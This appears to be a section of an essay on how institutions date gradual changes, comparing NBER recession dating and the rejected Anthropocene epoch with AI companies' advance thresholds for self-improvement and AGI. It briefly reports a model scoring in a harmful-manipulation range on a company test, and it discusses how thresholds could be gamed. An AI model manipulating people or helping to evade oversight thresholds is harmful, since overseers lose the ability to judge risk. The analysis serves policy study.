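A VentureBeat article concluded on 27 November that "we are not yet in a post-human Singularity", because people still set the agenda, supply the first strategies and have to make sense of the results. But the same sentence ends with "the threshold has clearly been crossed". These claims seem contradictory if the singularity is a single moment. They are consistent if the threshold is the start of a long transition that ends in the singularity, but then the article dates the start of the transition, not the singularity.

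Bauschard wrote a day later that the world was already entering the singularity. He admits that several of the November results are unchecked but says that his case doesn't depend on all of them. The case rests on a loop in which AI produces new knowledge and people use some of it to build better AI. AI models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, but the better exponent in the matrix result need not make AI cheaper, because earlier records of this kind relied on methods that would save work only for matrices far larger than any computer handles. His criterion is also very easy to meet, since a loop of some strength existed for years before November.

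By early December Musk had repeated his claim, this time after an entrepreneur posted a chart of solved Erdős problems. HeadTopics' *Elon Musk ยืนยันยุค AI Singularity มาถึงแล้ว ตลาดการเงินผันผวนตาม* reports that the count had risen from about 90 to more than 320, and recalls Yampolskiy's remark from July that rapid progress is not itself the singularity. The chart is consistent with that remark, because it shows that people and machines are solving more problems, but not that the machines can improve themselves or that anyone has lost control of them.

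Altman spoke of a "new renaissance" at an Amazon conference on 1 December. He expected progress to speed up again in 2027 and said that by the end of that year people's expectations of AI would have "totally changed", according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). Because few people try to date the start of the Renaissance to a single day, the term suits his gradual picture better than "singularity" did.

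## How institutions date gradual changes and draw lines in advance

No one had to act on the first day of the Renaissance, so no one needs to know its date. But a law that closed data centres when the singularity began, or a contract that expired then, would need a date. A critic can therefore object that a threshold with no exact position is useless for making decisions.

Institutions already handle gradual changes in two ways. They wait until a change has happened and then agree on a date for it, or they decide beforehand where to draw a line and what to do if someone crosses it.

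### A recession announced a year late

A committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when US recessions begin and end. The Commerce Department started printing the NBER's dates in 1961 without endorsing them, and the government publishes no recession dates of its own.

NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee sets no figures for "significant" or "a few". It looks mainly at six monthly measures, including employment, income, consumer spending and industrial production, without a fixed rule for weighting them. Under the *Miller* test a work must meet every condition in full, but the committee lets an extreme result on one criterion partly make up for a weak result on another.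 In early 2020 activity fell so far and so widely that the committee called it a recession, although the decline lasted only two months.

The committee dates the start of a recession by the month in which activity peaked. On 1 December 2008 it announced that activity had peaked in December 2007. The separate measures had peaked at different times, as NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008) explains:

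| Measure | Peak |
|---|---|
| Total output, measured by income | July–September 2007 |
| Employment, from a survey of households | November 2007 |
| Employment, from a survey of employers | December 2007 |
| Personal income, excluding government transfers | December 2007 |
| Industrial production | January 2008 |
| Total output, measured by spending | April–June 2008 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | June 2008 |

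The two measures of total output should be identical in theory, because every sale is somebody's income, yet their peaks were three quarters apart. Frankel (2008), a member of the committee, described output in *NBER Eggheads Finally Proclaim Recession* as a rough plateau from the autumn of 2007 to the summer of 2008. The committee chose December 2007 mainly because it trusted the survey of employers most, and employment in that survey had fallen every month since.

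The committee's announcements have come between 4 and 21 months after the turning point, and newspapers tend to mock it for being the last to know. "We deliberately get there last," Frankel replied. Government statisticians revise their figures for months, and the committee does not want to change a date after researchers have started using it. It has not changed one since 1978. Even after waiting, it names only a month, and says that it does not identify the "precise moment" at which a recession began.

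A committee could date the singularity in the same way. It would choose several measures, wait until the data were unlikely to change much, and name a month or a year. The date would depend partly on the committee's judgment, but the evidence would limit the choice. The NBER could perhaps have defended November 2007 or January 2008 as the start of the recession, but not 2005.

However, a recession is easier to date. Economic activity rises and then falls, so it has a highest point, even if the top is nearly flat. AI capabilities keep rising, so the committee would have to look for another sign, such as a change in their rate of growth, and that rate might also rise too smoothly to show a turning point. The NBER has been dating recessions since 1929 and can check that it treats each new one like the earlier ones, while a committee on the singularity would have no earlier cases to compare.

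The date also came too late to guide the response to the recession. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had started cutting interest rates in September 2007 and had lowered its main rate from 5.25% to 1% by the time of the announcement. It acted on signs of trouble without knowing whether a recession had officially begun. Similarly, a date for the singularity chosen afterwards would help historians, but a government trying to prevent harm would have to act without it.

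### The mud at the bottom of Crawford Lake

Geologists recently tried to set an exact start for the Anthropocene. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen proposed that name in the early 2000s for a new interval, arguing that human activity had ended the Holocene, the epoch that began 11,700 years ago. A working group formed in 2009 to study the idea, and in October 2023 it proposed an epoch starting around 1950, when population, energy use and pollution began to rise much faster.

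The rules for the geological time scale require a start that applies worldwide, and for the Anthropocene, the Anthropocene Working Group had to fix that start at a marker in one place. It chose Crawford Lake in Ontario, where deep-water sediment preserves a detailed record of chemical change, including plutonium from nuclear tests. The layers it proposed to assign to the new epoch were about 15 centimetres thick.

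The proposal had to win 60% of the votes in each of three committees, according to Zhong (2024), in *Are We in the ‘Anthropocene,’ the Human Age?*. It failed in the first, in a vote that ended on 4 March 2024. IUGS's *The Anthropocene*, a statement from the International Union of Geological Sciences, gives the result as 4 in favour and 12 against, with 3 abstentions. It also describes three objections:

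- People had been changing the planet long before 1950, through farming, the colonisation of the Americas and the Industrial Revolution.
- The new epoch would be shorter than a human lifetime, while other units of the time scale span thousands or millions of years.
- Human effects reached different places at different times, so no single instant can represent their beginning everywhere.

Only the third objection is that the Anthropocene has no starting moment. Someone who makes the first might accept an earlier date, and the second will weaken as time passes. Renato de Almeida, a geologist at the University of São Paulo, told Eos that the proposed start was still within the margin of error, and that geologists cannot know what changes will follow it. The 12 votes against the proposal therefore cannot all be counted as support for the view that the Anthropocene has a vague boundary.

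After the vote, Martin Head, one of the subcommission's vice-chairs, said that the subcommission had broken its own rules and had not let the working group revise its proposal. The IUGS nevertheless upheld the vote's result.

Some of the opponents wanted to call the Anthropocene an event instead. Philip Gibbard and his colleagues had proposed this in *The Anthropocene as an event, not an epoch* (2022). A geological event can last a very long time. The Great Oxidation Event, when oxygen built up in the atmosphere, took about 300 million years, and no committee has to approve its starting date. Writers on the singularity, by contrast, tend to use "event" for something that happens at a particular time.

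Edgeworth, Bauer and colleagues compare asking when the Anthropocene started to asking when the English language began, in *The Anthropocene Is More Than a Time Interval*. One can make a good case for several beginnings, but there was no exact moment. For example, the rapid spread of giant dams is one sign of faster change after 1950, but that steep rise grew out of much older dam building. Hundreds of thousands of smaller dams already existed by the early 1900s, and engineers built the Hoover Dam in the 1930s.

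*The Anthropocene is a prospective epoch/series, not a geological event* defends the epoch on the grounds that the planet has gone far beyond the natural variability of the Holocene, and that a start in the mid-twentieth century reflects this. Head also complained to Eos that an event of the kind Gibbard proposes is "always subject to reinterpretation". This is a real drawback, because calling the Anthropocene an event would not settle a disagreement between two geologists over whether a layer of soil belongs to it, as a date would.

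A proposal to date the singularity to 20 November 2026, when Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, would face the same three objections. AI had been contributing to research for years, it is too early to know what the proof will lead to, and most people's work did not change the next day. The proof would be a good marker, like the plutonium, because it has an exact date and anyone can check it, but a committee could accept everything the mathematicians said about it and still vote against the date.

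Something important could still have happened despite such a vote. The geologist Francine McCarthy, who worked on the Crawford Lake proposal, told Zhong that "we are in the Anthropocene, irrespective of a line on the time scale". Erle Ellis, who opposed the epoch, agreed that the evidence of human-caused change keeps growing. IUGS and ICS, the two bodies that approved the rejection, said in a joint statement that scientists and the public would keep using the word "Anthropocene".

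### Anthropic's twofold threshold

AI companies need to know when a new model requires stronger safeguards, and they can't wait fifteen years for a committee to decide, so several have set thresholds in advance. None of these thresholds defines the singularity, but some cover the self-improvement that many people regard as its start.

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic acknowledged after publishing version 3 of its policy that even this wording was ambiguous, since it could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 specifies the rate at which capabilities improve.

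The two readings can give different answers. Suppose researchers spend half of each project working and half waiting for experiments. If AI makes them twice as productive but the experiments take as long as before, each project takes three quarters of its original time. Productivity has doubled, but progress is only a third faster. The laboratory would have crossed the threshold under the reading Anthropic rejected, but would be well short of it under the one it chose.

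An earlier version of the policy instead measured the effective computing power behind the best model, which combines hardware with efficiency gains. Anthropic estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Two years of such growth in one year would be a roughly thousandfold increase. Effective computing power is easier to calculate than progress in capabilities, but it is further from what people care about, since a thousand times more computing power doesn't mean a thousand times more ability.

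The acceleration also has to be attributable to AI, which can make it unclear whether a case crosses the line. Suppose a laboratory's models improve 2.5 times as fast as before, but the laboratory has also bought many more chips. If the chips alone would have made progress 1.2 times as fast, AI contributed a factor of about 2.1, which is over the line. If they would have made it 1.3 times as fast, AI contributed about 1.9, which is under it. Nobody can rerun the year without AI to find out which figure is right.

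Anthropic makes this judgement about its own models. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company publishes risk reports, with some passages removed, and aims to have independent experts review them. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers and did not cross the threshold. That was consistent with its view in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

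A company that sets a threshold in advance may still have to judge whether a result has crossed it. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 that it had trained only to be helpful could run a campaign to influence people. The model scored within the range that the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and used simulated people as targets. These are sensible reasons to doubt the score, but Anthropic set the range, ran the test and decided how much the result should count.

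### OpenAI's two levels of self-improvement

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025, sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches the "Critical" level if it meets either of two conditions:

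- It works as a research scientist at a superhuman level.
- It brings about a generational improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's model o1 to its successor o3, in a fifth of the time that this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

An internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decide. At the Critical level, the framework requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

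The "fifth" is exact, but the other terms require judgment. OpenAI decides which improvements count as a new generation, and people could disagree about whether ten weeks at the faster pace is "several months". An assistant might also be as good as a mid-career engineer at writing code but much worse at noticing that an experiment is pointless. Whether the model reaches the High level then depends on how much each skill counts.

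Anthropic and OpenAI also chose different numbers. If AI tripled the pace of progress at both companies, Anthropic would be past its threshold, while OpenAI would be well short of the fivefold speed-up in its second condition. Neither company is necessarily mistaken, because each was deciding when to take certain precautions rather than trying to discover where self-improvement becomes momentous.

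### A panel to verify AGI

For about six months, an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI. OpenAI (2025) announced these terms on 28 October 2025.

OpenAI had to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. A ruling that OpenAI had reached AGI would therefore have benefited OpenAI and hurt Microsoft, which is a good reason for neither company to make that decision.

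The announcement did not specify the panel's members or the definition of AGI they would use. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces earlier versions of the clause. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". If the panel had used this definition, it would have had to decide how to measure "most". A system might outperform people at work that earns 55% of all wages but makes up only 40% of all hours worked, because it is better at highly paid office jobs than at cleaning or nursing.

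The $100 billion profit figure reported from OpenAI and Microsoft's 2023 agreement would not have been easy to apply either, because it required that OpenAI's systems have the *ability* to generate those profits, not that they had already done so. Somebody would have had to forecast the profits, and the two companies would have had opposite interests in the forecast.

The panel no longer seems to have a role. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel, but Willison took the quoted wording to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the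 same. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that no independent panel remains and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI.

The two companies thus replaced a disputable threshold with calendar dates, which neither can hasten or dispute. But the new terms are exact because they no longer depend on AI, and they will expire in 2030 whether AI has transformed the economy or hardly improved.

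### A model car and an old video game

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus predict when general AI will arrive. The site specifies a list of tests that a single system must pass, so that people can eventually judge which predictions were right.

For its question about the first "general AI" system, the system must do four things:

- It must hold a two-hour conversation, including images and audio, with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine.
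- It must assemble a complicated model car from the parts and instructions.
- It must score at least 75% in every subject of a large multiple-choice exam, and 90% on average.
- It must solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

A demonstration, a credible statement from the developers, or a majority vote of a three-person committee can settle the question. The official arrival date of general AI is the day somebody first describes the successful system in public, so a laboratory that kept its system secret for a year would delay that date by a year.

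A system that scored 74% in one subject would fail, even if it had proved the Riemann hypothesis. So would a system that could do everything except fit a wheel to the model car. A forecaster can accept this because she knew the rules when she made her prediction. But if a newspaper reported that general AI had not arrived, its readers would probably not guess that the system had failed only one small part of the test.

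Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI, which shows how quickly a careful list of criteria can become outdated. Among other things, the system must explore the first level of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. It must also score well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, with fewer than ten such exams in its training data. This limit was meant to ensure that the system could reason and had not just memorised the answers. But developers now train their models on much of the internet, which contains many more than ten SAT exams. Read literally, the condition would exclude nearly all of those models, including ones that solve much harder, previously unsolved problems.

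### What an exact line costs

A precise line gives people a reason to change the measured result without changing what it was supposed to measure. jasmi.news notes that many people thought the old AGI clause encouraged OpenAI to declare AGI early, because that would have freed it from obligations to Microsoft. A company that wanted to stay below a safety threshold could instead attribute a year of fast progress to its new chips, or release three small upgrades in place of one that would count as a new generation. Neither would require lying, because each is a matter of judgement.

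An exact line can also miss the event it is meant to identify. Journalists often define a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling output, which leaves little room for dispute. By that rule, there was no recession in 2001, although the NBER found one. The rule was also slower than the NBER in 2008. When the NBER announced a recession that December, output had not yet fallen for two quarters in a row.

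The NBER avoids these problems by having no fixed formula, which makes its dating hard to game. People accept its judgement partly because its members gain nothing from choosing one month over another, and because it has kept to its dates for decades. A company that assesses its own models has a stake in the result and no such record. If it also had no formula, outsiders would find it hard to tell a careful judgement from a convenient one. A fixed number at least lets them see when the company has moved the line.

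jasmi.news describes another cost, using climate change. People often treat 1.5 degrees of warming as the point after which disaster becomes unstoppable. In fact there are several regional tipping points, and scientists can't say exactly where they are. Fires and extinctions get worse on the way to 1.5 degrees, while officials argue about when the world will reach it. A line for AI could distract people in the same way if they took it to mean that everything below it was safe.

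### Early lines

Defenders of advance thresholds can reply that a decision needs a line in a useful place, even if the line doesn't mark a real boundary. A car's fuel light comes on when there is enough petrol for perhaps another fifty kilometres. "Nearly empty" is vague, and drivers don't think the tank becomes nearly empty at the moment the light comes on. The manufacturer chose a level that leaves time to reach a petrol station.

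The same reasoning applies to the earlier example, in which it becomes unclear whether the singularity has arrived once machines do 31% of AI research. Suppose the share rises by 10 percentage points a year and a government needs two years to prepare. To be ready before the unclear region starts, the government has to begin preparing by the time the share reaches 11%. It does not need to know where in the region the singularity begins, or whether such a point exists. Officials can explain why they chose 11%, and critics can challenge their estimate of how long the preparations will take.

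This only works if the change is slow enough. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose by about 25 points in six months. If the share in the example rose that fast, it would go from nothing to 100% in two years, and no percentage would give enough warning to a government that needed two years to prepare. The government would have to start while machines still did none of the research, and base its decision on forecasts or on progress in some earlier skill.

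Some of the companies' thresholds are better at confirming a change than warning of one. OpenAI calls its superhuman research scientist a leading indicator and the fivefold speed-up a lagging one. If a generation takes four weeks and OpenAI waits six months to confirm that the pace will last, it will go through about six generations of models before it meets the speed-up condition. The NBER's announcements are similarly delayed, but here the decision depends on the announcement. Anthropic's earlier wording addressed this by counting projected accelerations as well as observed ones, which allows the company to act sooner but relies on a forecast.

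An early line will also produce false alarms. A government might pause AI research at 11% when progress would have stalled at 15% anyway, delaying useful medicines for nothing. How early to draw the line therefore depends on the costs of pausing needlessly and of pausing too late. Suppose a pause costs $1 billion and, if machines were about to take over the research, would prevent a $100 billion loss from carrying on without safeguards. The pause is then worth ordering as soon as the chance of that takeover is above 1%. That chance may be hard to estimate, but officials can act on an estimate without deciding on which day the singularity begins.
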